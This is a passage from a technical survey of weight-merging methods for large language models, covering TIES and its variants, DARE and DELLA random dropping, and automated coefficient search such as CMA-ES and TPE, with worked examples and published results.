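The right λ can also be much smaller than a builder might expect. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) found that as λ rose, the merged TIES delta quickly grew longer and accuracy fell. It attributes this growth to trimming, which removes the small entries that would pull an average towards zero, and to the sign election, which removes the opposing entries that would cancel the rest. The study's chosen values were 0.1 for TIES and 1.0 for task arithmetic.

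### The settings in mergekit

Arcee AI's *mergekit* documentation describes TIES as task arithmetic with sparsification and sign consensus. The user gives each model a weight (the merge coefficient) and a density, and can vary both by layer or by type of matrix. A third setting, normalisation, controls whether the program averages or sums the remaining changes.

The coefficients come into play before the election. *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) writes this version of the rule as

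elected sign = sign(c₁ × t₁ + c₂ × t₂ + …)

A builder can therefore lower the language delta's coefficient so that it doesn't override a small chat vector. In the five-weight example, coefficients of 1 for chat and 0.3 for language scale the changes at weight 1 to +2 and −1.8, so TIES keeps the chat change.

The result at the other weights depends on normalisation. With it on, mergekit divides the weighted sum of the surviving changes by the sum of their coefficients, so the coefficient cancels at any weight where only one change survives. The merged delta is then (+2, −5, +4, −2, +1.5), and the language changes at weights 2 and 3 keep their full size despite the coefficient of 0.3. With normalisation off, the merged delta is (+2, −1.5, +1.2, −2, +1.5).

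Under normalisation, a coefficient affects which sign wins a conflict and how two agreeing entries are mixed, but not the size of an entry that has no other to mix with. Someone who halves the chat coefficient to get a model to answer in Chinese, as Huang and colleagues did with task arithmetic, may find that much of the chat vector hasn't shrunk.

### With one delta there is nothing to elect

People sometimes use TIES to add a single delta to a model that already contains the other training. The sign step then does nothing, because the entries left after trimming have no other delta's signs to conflict with.

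Ratzlaff, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning*, applied TIES to a version of Mistral that had lost some of its skill with text while learning to handle images. They gave mergekit the image model as the base and the original Mistral as the only other model. With only one set of changes, there were no sign conflicts to resolve, and they point out that the method only involved trimming and weighted addition. At a coefficient of 0.1, the GSM8K score rose from 32.8% to 43.1%, above the original Mistral's 39.5%. At 0.5, accuracy on one set of questions about images fell from 55% to 14%.

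*Adapting Multilingual Models to Code-Mixed Tasks via Model Merging* (2025) likewise compares task arithmetic with TIES by adding one delta at a time. Each delta comes from continual pretraining on text that switches between two languages. Any difference between the two methods has to come from trimming or scaling. Anyone who adds a single delta in mergekit also needs to turn off normalisation, because otherwise the delta's coefficient cancels out.

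The choice of reference model in a chat merge therefore determines whether TIES has sign conflicts to resolve. If the reference is the original base model, the chat vector and the language delta are both inputs to the merge, and their signs can conflict. If the reference is the continually pretrained model and the chat vector is the only delta, there are no sign conflicts, so TIES just trims the chat vector and adds it to the model.

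### The original tests

Yadav and colleagues tested TIES in 2023 by merging models that had each learned one narrow task, such as answering science questions or recognising paraphrases. With settings tuned on validation data, merged T5-large models averaged 76.9 with TIES and 73.3 with task arithmetic. The separate models averaged 88.8, so TIES closed a little under a quarter of the gap between task arithmetic and the separate models.

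Without tuning, the result could go the other way. On the smaller T5-base, TIES with its default settings scored 69.7 and task arithmetic 73.2.

None of these merges involved a chat vector. They combined several deltas, each from fine-tuning on one task, and sign election is better suited to several deltas than to two. When seven deltas of similar size are merged, the elected sign reflects some agreement among them, but when a chat vector is merged with a language delta, it is just the sign of whichever is larger at that weight.

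The advantage may also shrink in larger models. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) merged between two and eight fine-tuned versions of Google's PaLM 2, at sizes from 1 to 64 billion parameters. When these versions were fine-tuned from the instruction-tuned 64B model, averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE-TIES performed about equally well. Yadav and colleagues suggest that resolving interference matters less at that size because the model has so much spare capacity relative to a small fine-tuning set. The fine-tuning tasks were again narrow, and the merges included no large language delta.

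### Low-resource languages and TIES-SV

In *Unlocking the Potential of Model Merging for Low-Resource Languages*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used TIES to merge two deltas. They continually pretrained Llama 2 7B on each of seven languages (Tamil, Telugu, Odia, Bengali, Tibetan, Uyghur and Mongolian) and fine-tuned the original base model on English instructions and mathematics problems. They then merged each language delta with the English instruction delta, which is narrower than a commercial chat vector because it came only from supervised training.

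TIES averaged 46.80 across the seven languages, against 43.42 for a weighted average and 42.11 for fine-tuning the continually pretrained models on the same English data. Task arithmetic was not tested, so we can't tell how much the sign election contributed.

Bengali, which had the most pretraining text, was the exception, with the merge scoring 40.31 and ordinary fine-tuning 42.19. In the Bengali run, merging scored higher at every checkpoint below about 10 billion tokens, after which its scores levelled off and fine-tuning overtook it.

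Tao and colleagues suspected that the sign election was at fault. Their tuning usually favoured a density of 0.2 for the instruction delta and 1.0 for the language delta, so every instruction entry that survived trimming could conflict in sign with a language entry. They fixed those densities and measured the share of instruction entries that TIES discarded as Bengali training went on. It rose by about 4 percentage points, to roughly 24%.

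That is well below the 50% expected if half the entries conflicted and the language delta always determined the sign. Trimming had left only the largest instruction changes, and many of those were evidently larger than the language changes they conflicted with. The count also can't show that the extra discards caused the plateau, because the language delta was changing in other ways too.

Their remedy, TIES-SV, adds what they call a slack variable:

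1. Find every weight where the election would discard the instruction entry.
2. Rank these weights by how much larger the opposing language entry is.
3. Starting with the narrowest gaps, keep the instruction entry after all, up to a set share. They chose 4%, to match the observed rise.

Suppose an instruction entry is +2 at two weights, where the language entries are −2.1 and −6. TIES-SV restores the instruction entry at the first weight but not at the second. It therefore loses little of the language delta for each instruction entry it restores, but it doesn't change the outcome of the most lopsided conflicts, which become more common as the language delta grows.

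The Bengali average rose from 40.31 to 40.83. The merged model solved one more mathematics problem out of 200, classified one more text correctly out of 204 and answered about 16 more reading questions correctly out of 2,880. Tao and colleagues call the improvement surprising for such a simple change, but it is too small to be strong evidence, and the merged model still scores below ordinary fine-tuning. The arithmetic of the sign election supports their broader argument, that size alone is a poor way to choose between two models' changes, better than these scores do.

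They also merged the Mongolian and Uyghur deltas together with the instruction delta. The three-way merge scored 30.61 on Mongolian and 52.40 on Uyghur, compared with 32.56 and 52.43 for the separate merges. Adding the second language lowered the Mongolian score by only about two points and barely changed the Uyghur score, even though they reused the earlier settings without a new search.

### Cross-axis TIES

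Ha Xuan, Le and Tran-Truong (2026), in *DeltaMerge-LowRes*, propose a version of TIES for one language delta and one task delta, which they call cross-axis TIES. It trims each delta to its top 20% and elects signs as usual, but scales the deltas in a new way. They run 50 unlabelled sentences through the language-adapted and task-adapted models and measure how far each delta shifts the output of every layer. Each layer's two coefficients are proportional to these shifts and add up to 1.

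They compare it with a "sparsity-aware" rule that has no sign election. This rule ranks weights by the combined size of their two entries, keeps the top 20%, and adds both entries at each one, whatever their signs. In the five-weight example, keeping three weights and using coefficients of 1 would give (−4, −6, +4.1, 0, 0). The chat change at weight 1 partly survives, but the changes at the two weights that mattered mainly to chat are lost because the language delta dominates the ranking.

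The clearest differences came in summarisation with mT5-base, a small multilingual model. The scores are chrF, which measures how many short runs of characters a summary shares with a reference:

| Language | Task delta only | Plain addition | Sparsity-aware rule | Cross-axis TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.14 | 7.51 | 9.95 | 11.58 |
| Hausa | 17.30 | 14.45 | 17.20 | 21.19 |
| Swahili | 16.85 | 17.98 | 19.01 | 23.76 |
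| Yoruba | 18.91 | 10.62 | 16.73 | 17.84 |

In Yoruba, adding the language delta seriously hurt performance. Cross-axis TIES recovered most of the loss but still scored slightly below the model with no language delta. Ha Xuan and colleagues attribute this to a noisy delta, trained on only about 5 million tokens. In question answering, cross-axis TIES had an average F1 score of 22.05, compared with 21.26 for addition, but it trailed addition by about half a point in topic classification and named-entity recognition.

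The summarisation gains are large, but the scores for addition and for the task delta alone come from one training run each, compared with three for the other two methods. All the deltas were low-rank, meaning each was the product of two thin matrices, and both models were far smaller than a modern chat model. Ha Xuan and colleagues say they have not checked whether the ranking holds at 7 billion parameters or with full deltas.

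Their explanation that the election filters for changes that help both the language and the task is also doubtful. With two deltas, it doesn't do this, because it keeps the larger entry at every conflict, even when the opposing entry is nearly as large, and keeps every entry where the other delta has none. *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* describes a rule closer to their description, called SCE, which keeps an entry only where all the deltas agree in sign. In the five-weight example, that rule would drop both deltas' changes at weights 1 and 4.

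Trimming may explain much of the gain more simply. It discards four fifths of each delta, which should help whenever full addition moves the model too far, as it seems to have done in Yoruba. The sparsity-aware rule also beat addition in all four languages without electing any signs. It did worse than cross-axis TIES in all four, but the two rules trim differently, so we can't attribute that gap to sign election alone.

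Simple merging methods remain competitive for adding a language to an instruction-tuned model. *Merge and Conquer* (2026) found that linear averaging and task arithmetic did best overall in merges for Basque, Galician, Catalan and Spanish. TIES has also not replaced language training. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) tried merging models trained on separate corpora, including a German one, and found that continual pretraining generally did better for the same compute.

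## DARE: random dropping, and why it fails on large deltas

DARE, short for "drop and rescale", sets a chosen share of a delta's entries to zero at random, whatever their size, and scales up the rest to compensate. In *Language Models are Super Mario*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that many fine-tuned models still work after losing 90% of their delta entries. They also hoped that dropping entries would reduce interference between deltas in a merge. The finding holds up well for small deltas, but there is much less support for the idea that dropping entries reduces interference.

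### Drop and rescale

Let p be the drop rate, so the density is 1 − p. For each entry δ of a delta, DARE draws a random number m, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and computes

new entry = (1 − m) × δ / (1 − p)

At a drop rate of 90%, an entry of 0.002 becomes 0 nine times out of ten and 0.020 the rest of the time, so its average is still 0.002.

The same is true of a layer's output. Most weights in a language model multiply an input, and the layer adds up the products. If the inputs are x₁ to xₙ, the delta changes one output by

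Δh = δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + … + δₙxₙ

After DARE, each term is δⱼxⱼ / (1 − p) with probability 1 − p and zero with probability p. Its expected value is therefore

(1 − p) × δⱼxⱼ / (1 − p) + p × 0 = δⱼxⱼ

Expectation is linear, so the expected change in the layer's output is still Δh. DARE leaves the base weights unchanged, so the layer's total expected output also stays the same. The proof covers one layer with fixed inputs and doesn't hold exactly for a full network, because the operations between layers are nonlinear.

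Rescaling is essential because dropping 90% of the entries would otherwise shrink the delta's average effect to a tenth. Yu and colleagues compared the internal outputs of WizardMath-7B, a mathematics model trained from Llama 2, before and after dropping 90%. The cosine similarity between them stayed above 0.95 with rescaling but fell to about 0.68 without it.

Rescaling doesn't suit trimming by size, however. Keeping the largest 30% of delta entries in 7B models gave a GSM8K score of 46.70, but scaling those entries up by 1/0.3 cut it to 0.37. These entries account for much more than 30% of a delta's total size, so scaling them up overshoots.

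A builder can add the thinned deltas together (DARE-Linear) or combine them by sign election (DARE-TIES). *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes DARE-TIES as TIES with random dropping in place of the trimming step. Yu and colleagues instead ran all of TIES, including trimming, on deltas that DARE had already thinned.

### The noise that dropping adds

A builder draws the random numbers only once, so it matters how far a single draw can stray from the average. Write cⱼ for the contribution δⱼxⱼ. After DARE, its expected square is cⱼ² / (1 − p), and subtracting the square of its mean leaves a variance of cⱼ² × p / (1 − p). The draws are independent, so the variances add up:

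variance of the output = p / (1 − p) × (c₁² + c₂² + … + cₙ²)

*DARE the Extreme* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) argues that an unchanged expectation is therefore not enough, and proves a bound on the actual error. For drop rates above one half, this bound is about 2.7 standard deviations and holds with 95% probability.

For a single weight with an input of 1, the standard deviation is the size of the entry times √(p / (1 − p)):

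| Size of entry | Drop rate | Multiplier | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 90% | 3 | 0.006 |
| 0.002 | 99% | 9.9 | 0.020 |
| 0.03 | 10% | 0.33 | 0.010 |
| 0.03 | 90% | 3 | 0.090 |

Dropping a tenth of a large delta can therefore add more noise than dropping nine tenths of a small one.

Doubling every entry in the delta doubles both its effect and the noise from dropping, so the ratio between them doesn't depend on the delta's size. DARE probably fails on large deltas because the noise also disturbs what the model learned in pretraining, and a network can tolerate only so much disturbance.

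### Which deltas tolerate dropping

Yu and colleagues found that deltas within the usual fine-tuning range of about 0.002 generally tolerate a drop rate of 90%. Their measurements for 13B models show how much the choice of base model matters:

| Model | Subtracted base | Range of the middle 80% of entries |
|---|---|---|
| WizardLM (instruction following) | Llama 2 | ±0.0016 |
| WizardMath | Llama 2 | ±0.0006 |
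| Code Alpaca | Llama 2 | ±0.00003 |
| WizardCoder | Code Llama Python | ±0.0002 |
| WizardCoder | Llama 2 | ±0.038 |

The last two rows describe the same model. Meta made Code Llama by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens of mostly code, and WizardCoder's developers then fine-tuned its Python version. WizardCoder's delta from Llama 2 includes that extra training. When Yu and colleagues dropped 10% of this larger delta, the model's scores fell to 0, from 63.41 on HumanEval and 55.4 on MBPP.

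Deng and colleagues found a second case in MetaMath-Llemma 7B, whose training included a large corpus of mathematical text. Its delta entries average 0.017 in size. These are its GSM8K scores, starting from 64.5 with nothing dropped:

| Share dropped | DARE | Random dropping, no rescaling | Keeping the largest entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51.0 | 52.5 | 63.0 |
| 30% | 0 | 6.5 | 61.0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 47.5 |

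For a delta entry of 0.017, the formula gives noise of about 0.006 at a 10% drop rate, where the model lost some of its ability, and about 0.011 at 30%, where it lost all of it. WizardCoder also failed completely at a noise level of about 0.010.

This isn't a universal threshold. At a drop rate of 99%, even an entry of 0.0006 has noise of only 0.006, yet WizardMath-13B failed at that rate while WizardMath-70B still performed well. Larger models generally tolerated more dropping, but WizardLM-70B's instruction following declined sharply at 90%. Yu and colleagues suggest that following instructions depends on more of the delta than mathematics or code does. If so, that is a reason for caution even with small chat vectors.

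They also tried dropping 10% of WizardLM-13B's full weights instead of its delta, and its score on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 67.20 to 8.56. They take this as evidence that fine-tuning unlocks abilities the base model already has. A simpler explanation, based on the noise formula, is that full weights are much larger than fine-tuning changes, so dropping them adds more noise.

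### What this means for language deltas

A language delta comes from the same kind of training that made WizardCoder's delta so large. To keep the noise per weight to 0.006, a builder can drop only about 4% of the delta's entries if they are 0.03 in size, or about 26% if they are 0.01.

Not every language delta will be that large. Code Llama was further trained on more than 100 times as much text as the Traditional Chinese and Chichewa models described earlier. A delta's size also depends on training settings such as the learning rate, so builders should measure it before choosing a drop rate.

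Merging programs allow a separate density for each model, so a builder can drop entries from the chat vector while keeping all or nearly all of the language delta. An automated search covered in the next section also gave a Japanese model a higher density than the other models in its merge. Adding the chat vector directly to the continually pretrained model also avoids the problem, because the language delta then never goes through DARE.

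If a large delta needs thinning, keeping its largest entries looks safer than dropping entries at random. MetaMath-Llemma lost only 3.5 points when Deng and colleagues removed the smallest 30% of its delta. For large deltas they recommend WANDA, which ranks each entry by its size times the typical size of its input. Pruning with WANDA gave a score of 54.5 at a drop rate of 50%, seven points above ranking by size alone, but it requires sample text to measure the inputs.

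Another option is to keep the delta small during training. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with a penalty on its distance from the original weights. At a drop rate of 99%, the model scored 88.17% accuracy on a sentiment test, compared with 51.00% without the penalty. They didn't try this in continual pretraining, where keeping the delta small might also limit how much of the language the model learns.

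Language merges provide little direct evidence about random dropping. In the Sailor merge, Yu and colleagues tested DARE, TIES and Breadcrumbs, which removes both the smallest and the largest entries. The poor scores reported earlier were the best that any of the three methods achieved, but these results don't isolate the effect of random dropping.

### Fewer collisions, the same expected interference

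If DARE drops entries from two deltas independently, the deltas rarely change the same weight. At a drop rate of 90%, both entries survive at only 1% of weights, but this doesn't mean that 99% of the interference has gone.

But the surviving entries are ten times larger. Suppose both deltas have an entry of 0.002 at some weight. Their product is 0.000004. After DARE, both survive with probability 0.01, and their product is then 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. The expected product is 0.01 × 0.0004, which is again 0.000004. In general,

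(1 − p)² × [a / (1 − p)] × [b / (1 − p)] = a × b

The cross term a'Hb from the earlier discussion of interference is a weighted sum of such products, so the same cancellation applies to it. DARE-Linear makes collisions rarer but correspondingly more severe.

The noise also has a cost of its own. If each delta has a coefficient of 1, the second-order formula for the loss gives

expected loss after DARE = loss of the plain sum + ½ × p / (1 − p) × sum of Hᵢᵢ(aᵢ² + bᵢ²)

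Here Hᵢᵢ is the curvature for weight i. Where the loss curves upward, the added term is positive, so dropping entries raises the loss on average. In the earlier two-weight example, the plain sum of the chat vector and the orthogonal language delta had a chat loss of 5. Dropping each entry with probability one half raises the expected loss to 15. The increase is extreme because two weights are too few to average out the noise. With billions of small entries, the added term may be negligible, and the thinned merge should perform about as well as the plain sum.

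Khan, Navin Kumar R and Akhil P (*Altair-Nidhogg*, 2026) tested this in November 2026 on Laya, a small model that answers multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned four specialists for tasks such as resisting injected instructions and handling long inputs. They subtracted a plain fine-tune of Laya from each specialist to get four deltas, then added all four to that fine-tune.

At full strength, the sum lowered general accuracy by 9.0 points and kept 42% of the specialists' gains on average. Before running DARE, Khan and colleagues had predicted that it would recover at least 3 points of accuracy if thinning really removes interference. It recovered none:

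| Merge of four specialists | Change in general accuracy | Specialist gains kept |
|---|---|---|
| Full sum | −9.0 points | 42% |
| Full sum, DARE at 50% | −9.6 points | 44% |
| Full sum, DARE at 90% | −9.5 points | 38% |
| Full sum, 90% dropped without rescaling | +0.2 points | 22% |
| Sum with coefficients of 0.5 | +1.1 points | 75% |
| TIES, density 20%, λ = 1 | +1.5 points | 64% |

The DARE rows are averages over three sets of random draws. Halving the coefficients improved the merge, which suggests that the full sum had moved the weights too far. DARE preserves the expected size of that move, so it can't correct the overshoot.

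Laya is an unusual test case because it has 421 million parameters and doesn't generate text, and because its specialists shared most of their training data. Their deltas had an average cosine of 0.45, largely because each was computed by subtracting the same plain fine-tune. A chat vector and a language delta may overlap much less. But the expected-product argument holds whatever the cosine, and the Laya results are consistent with it.

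### The WizardLM merges

The main evidence that DARE helps merging comes from Yu and colleagues. They merged WizardLM, WizardMath and Code Alpaca, all trained from Llama 2 13B. On its own, WizardLM scored 67.20 on AlpacaEval and 36.59 on HumanEval. WizardMath scored 64.22 on GSM8K, and Code Alpaca only 23.78 on HumanEval. In each cell below, the first score is without DARE and the second with it:

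| Merge | Method | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM + WizardMath | Task arithmetic | 67.04 / 67.45 | 66.34 / 66.26 | 28.66 / 26.83 |
| WizardLM + WizardMath | TIES | 68.63 / 68.70 | 15.77 / 36.16 | 37.80 / 36.59 |
| WizardLM + code | Task arithmetic | 68.07 / 67.83 | – | 31.70 / 35.98 |
| WizardLM + code | TIES | 63.63 / 67.15 | – | 0 / 18.29 |
| WizardMath + code | Task arithmetic | – | 64.67 / 65.05 | 8.54 / 10.37 |
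| WizardMath + code | TIES | – | 63.23 / 64.82 | 9.76 / 10.37 |
| All three | Task arithmetic | 69.03 / 69.28 | 58.45 / 56.48 | 18.29 / 23.17 |
| All three | TIES | 65.91 / 72.50 | 62.55 / 58.00 | 21.95 / 29.27 |

Adding DARE to task arithmetic changed scores little. AlpacaEval scores moved by less than half a point and GSM8K scores by at most two points. HumanEval scores rose in three of the four merges, but the largest gain, 4.88 points, equals only eight of the test's 164 problems.

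DARE's large gains came when it was combined with TIES, mostly on merges where TIES alone had done badly. It raised the HumanEval score of the instruction and code merge from 0 to 18.29, but plain task arithmetic scored 31.70 and WizardLM alone scored 36.59. It also more than doubled the GSM8K score of the TIES merge of WizardLM and WizardMath, to 36.16, but plain task arithmetic scored 66.34. The three-way merge is better evidence for DARE-TIES, which scored highest of the four versions on AlpacaEval and HumanEval.

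Merging models fine-tuned from BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, gave similar results on a smaller scale. Across five merging methods, DARE changed average performance by −0.03% to +0.84%, with the largest gain under TIES. DARE still became popular with hobbyists, helped by a merge, covered in a later section, that briefly topped a public leaderboard.

### Why TIES gains more than task arithmetic

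Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to trimming. TIES normally discards small entries that still matter, but after DARE many entries are already zero, so trimming removes those first and does less harm.

The sign election may matter more. Suppose two deltas have opposite signs at a weight, and a is the smaller entry. Without dropping, TIES always discards a. If DARE drops each entry with probability p, then a survives alone with probability p × (1 − p) and is rescaled to a / (1 − p), so its expected contribution is p × a. At a drop rate of 90%, the smaller entry keeps 90% of its value on average instead of none.

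Where the entries agree in sign, TIES averages them, so their contribution is (a + b) / 2. After DARE, the expected contribution is (a + b) × (1 + p) / 2, or 95% of the plain sum at a drop rate of 90%. Heavy random dropping thus makes TIES behave, on average, much like task arithmetic, because few sign conflicts remain for the election to resolve.

Deep, Bhardwaj and Poria (2024), in *DELLA-Merging*, provide a useful check because they ran the same merges with and without the election. They also tested DELLA, their own version of DARE, which gives larger entries a better chance of surviving. These are their results for WizardLM and the code model:

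| Dropping step | MBPP with election | MBPP without election | AlpacaEval with election | AlpacaEval without election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33.2 | 73.3 | 67.2 |
| Keep the largest entries | 9.6 | 34.6 | 77.4 | 64.9 |
| DARE | 32.8 | 33.0 | 79.4 | 67.6 |
| DELLA | 35.2 | 34.8 | 79.7 | 65.7 |

In this merge, leaving out the sign election improved the code score as much as DARE did, and without the election, random dropping made no difference. The model that scored zero could probably still program, given that WizardLM alone scored 31.4. Deep and colleagues found that the merge that kept the largest entries produced outputs more like chat than structured code, which could fail automated tests even if the model can program.

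The AlpacaEval scores complicate the explanation because they were higher with sign election in every row. DARE with election scored 12 points more than the plain sum, so the two merges were not equivalent. Deep and colleagues tuned the drop rate and λ, which may account for part of the gap, or the election itself may help instruction following.

Their three-way merge is weak evidence that dropping helps without a sign election. MBPP was 0 with no dropping and 30.2 with DARE, but the average printed beside that zero doesn't match the three scores in its row, and Yu and colleagues got 29.80 from a plain sum of the same three models.

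### Does the choice have to be random?

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models*, explain DARE through the loss instead of the layer outputs. To a first approximation, changing a weight changes the loss by the size of the change times the gradient. DARE enlarges each surviving entry by p / (1 − p) of its value and removes all of each dropped entry. With a share 1 − p surviving and a share p dropped, the two effects cancel:

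(1 − p) × p / (1 − p) − p = 0

The errors cancel as long as the choice of entries is unrelated to the product of an entry and its gradient, even if the choice isn't random. To test this, Tang and colleagues multiplied every negative entry by a fixed number, such as 0.7, and every positive entry by another number chosen to compensate. GSM8K scores stayed between 74 and 76, about the same as with random selection. When they grouped the entries by the sign of the product of entry and gradient, the best score was 26.76 and the rest were close to zero, because all the errors then changed the loss in the same direction.

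They could even reverse the signs of randomly chosen entries with little harm, as long as the other entries compensated. Reversing signs destroyed performance in the experiments by Yadav and colleagues described earlier, but those experiments reversed the largest entries, and the other entries did not compensate.

This account explains why small deltas survive heavy dropping, but not why large ones fail. Neither the size of the delta nor the drop rate affects the cancellation, so WizardCoder should have survived losing 10% of its delta. The account assumes that the gradients don't depend on which entries DARE drops, but dropping entries changes the model's weights, which changes the gradients. This change is negligible for a small delta, but for a large one it produces the extra loss in the second-order formula above.

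### DELLA

DELLA ranks the entries in each row of a weight matrix by size and spaces their drop rates evenly around p, with the lowest rate for the largest entry. It then divides each remaining entry by the probability of keeping it, so the expected output is again unchanged.

The benefit is less noise. Take two entries of sizes 3 and 1, each with an input of 1. Dropping each with probability 0.5 gives a variance of 9 + 1 = 10. With drop rates of 0.3 for the larger and 0.7 for the smaller, the variance is

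(0.3 / 0.7) × 9 + (0.7 / 0.3) × 1 ≈ 6.2

The standard deviation falls by about a fifth, which is far too little to make up for a language delta ten times the size of a chat vector. DELLA uses only ranks within a delta, so it can't adjust for that difference in size.

Deep and colleagues report that DELLA beat merging without dropping by 11.1 points on average, but their no-dropping baseline included the sign election, which caused the zero scores on code. Without the election, DELLA and no dropping were within about a point of each other in all three two-model merges. With the election, DELLA beat DARE by 1.2 points on average. This isn't strong evidence that DELLA is better, because they chose the settings using the same benchmarks and DELLA has one more setting to tune. Ranking entries by size times input, as WANDA does, gave lower averages than ranking by size alone.

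### Rescaling by less

Deng and colleagues still drop delta entries at random but scale up the remaining ones by less than 1 / (1 − p). This weakens the delta's average effect and reduces the noise in the same proportion. At a drop rate of 99%, the standard multiplier is 100, but the best values for BERT were about 56 on a grammar test and 30 on a sentiment test. A builder can choose the multiplier using validation scores, or use a single batch of unlabelled text to find the value that changes the model's outputs least.

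On GSM8K, choosing the multiplier from validation scores raised WizardMath-7B from 47.10 to 49.81 at a drop rate of 95% and from 0 to 35.63 at 99%. The full model scored 54.90, so dropping still clearly reduced performance.

A DARE-Linear merge with coefficient c multiplies each surviving entry by c / (1 − p). Lowering c is therefore equivalent to rescaling by less, so builders who tune their coefficients after dropping already get this benefit.

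## Searching for coefficients and densities

A DARE-TIES merge of three models has at least six settings, because each model needs a coefficient and a density. Builders often choose these by hand or copy them from another merge. A program can instead try hundreds of combinations and keep the one that scores best. For one well-known Japanese merge, this search raised accuracy on mathematics problems from 35.2% to 52.0%. For another merge, it did no better than a single language delta with a sensible coefficient for the chat vector.

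### The search loop

The search methods in this section all repeat the same four steps:

1. Propose values for the coefficients and densities.
2. Merge the models with those values.
3. Run the merged model on a development set, which is a set of questions reserved for tuning, and compute a score.
4. Use the score to choose the next values to try.

One pass through the loop is a trial. The score is usually the share of correct answers, so it has no usable gradient with respect to the coefficients, but search methods need only the scores.

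Trying every combination soon becomes impractical. With six settings and five values for each, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 possible merges, and with ten values for each there are a million. Most of the time goes to evaluating the merges rather than making them. Song and Utiyama (2026) found in *OPTIMER* that evaluation took 89.8% of the time of each trial and merging took 10.2%.

### CMA-ES

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) was the only search algorithm that mergekit offered in 2025, according to *Mergenetic* (Minut, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025). It treats each combination of settings as a point in space and draws new points from a probability distribution, which it moves and reshapes as scores come in.

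1. Choose a centre for the cloud and a step size σ, which controls how widely the cloud spreads.
2. Draw a small batch of candidates from a normal distribution around the centre. A covariance matrix C sets the shape of the cloud, which is round at first.
3. Merge and score each candidate, then rank them. The later steps use only the ranking, so it makes no difference whether the winner leads by one point or by ten.
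4. Move the centre to a weighted average of the better candidates, with the best counting most.
5. Stretch the cloud in the directions where the better candidates lay.
6. Increase σ if the centre has kept moving the same way over recent batches, and reduce it if the moves have cancelled out. Then draw the next batch.

Leaving out one term that tracks the path of the centre, the fifth step is

new C = (1 − r) × C + r × weighted average of yy'

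Here y is a good candidate's distance from the old centre divided by σ, and r is a small number that controls how quickly the shape changes.

Suppose a builder is tuning a chat coefficient and a language coefficient, and the cloud is centred on (0.5, 0.5). The two best candidates in a batch are (0.8, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.3). If they count equally, the centre moves to (0.7, 0.35). Both candidates had a higher chat coefficient and a lower language coefficient than the old centre, so the covariance between the coefficients becomes negative. The next batch will contain more candidates with one coefficient raised and the other lowered. Someone who tuned one coefficient at a time could easily miss this relationship.

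Published runs may need hundreds of trials, as Song and Zheng point out, and each trial takes GPU time.

### The tree-structured Parzen estimator

The tree-structured Parzen estimator, or TPE, belongs to a family of methods called Bayesian optimisation, which build a statistical model of past trials to decide what to try next. Song and Utiyama used it as follows:

1. Run 20 trials with random settings.
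2. Rank all the trials so far and split them into a good group, such as the top 10%, and the rest.
3. Estimate how densely each group covers the space of settings, by placing a small bump at each trial and adding the bumps together. Call the density of the good group ℓ and that of the rest g.
4. Try the settings where ℓ / g is largest, add the result to the record and return to the second step.

The reason for using this ratio comes from Bayes' rule. If a share γ of trials is good, the probability that a trial at a given point belongs to the good group is

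γℓ / (γℓ + (1 − γ)g)

Dividing top and bottom by g shows that this probability depends only on ℓ / g and rises with it. With γ = 0.1, a point where ℓ is nine times g has a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.9), or 50%. TPE can also propose several points at once, so a builder with eight GPUs can run eight trials in parallel.

### A Japanese mathematics model

Akiba, Shing and colleagues at Sakana AI in Tokyo used CMA-ES to build a model that solves mathematics problems in Japanese (*Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, 2024; journal version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). They merged three models derived from Mistral 7B: the Japanese model Shisa Gamma and two English mathematics models, WizardMath and Abel. The DARE-TIES merge had one coefficient and one density for each model, six settings in total.

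The final test was the Japanese version of MGSM, whose 250 problems come from the GSM8K test set. For the search, the researchers translated the other 1,069 problems in that set into Japanese. They had first tried the GSM8K training set, but the mathematics models had already trained on it, which made the scores unreliable. An answer counted as correct only if its last number was right and its reasoning was in Japanese.

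The search began with every setting at 0.5 and σ at 1/6. Each batch had nine candidates, the default for six settings, so the 1,000 trials took about 111 batches. The final model came from the trial with the highest accuracy on the 1,069 problems.

| Model | Japanese MGSM | Average of nine Japanese tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel | 30.0 | 56.5 |
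| TIES, untuned | 4.4 | 63.7 |
| DARE-TIES, untuned | 35.2 | 66.3 |
| DARE-TIES, searched | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| WizardMath, fine-tuned on the search problems | 43.2 | 55.9 |

The searched merge solved 42 more of the 250 problems than untuned DARE-TIES, too many to attribute to chance. But the untuned merges used settings from a popular tutorial, so the comparison doesn't show how the search would have done against a few hours of manual tuning.

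WizardMath, one of the mathematics models, solves 83.2% of GSM8K in English but scored 18.4% here, where a correct solution written in English counted as wrong. Much of the improvement from merging probably came from making an existing ability usable in Japanese. That is useful to someone building a model, but less surprising than a new mathematical ability would be.

Fine-tuning on the same 1,069 problems was less effective. The best of six fine-tuned models reached 43.2 and lost about four points on the nine general Japanese tests. The searched merge gained about four points over Shisa Gamma on those tests, but half of that gain came from one of them, MGSM. Reading comprehension rose from 73.9 to 89.5, while the score for judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 72.1 to 65.7.

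### The evolved settings

The three coefficients were similar, at a little over 0.6 each, and added up to nearly 2. Akiba and colleagues conclude that amplifying the models' contributions worked better than averaging them. Averaging three models would have kept only about a third of what was unique to each delta.

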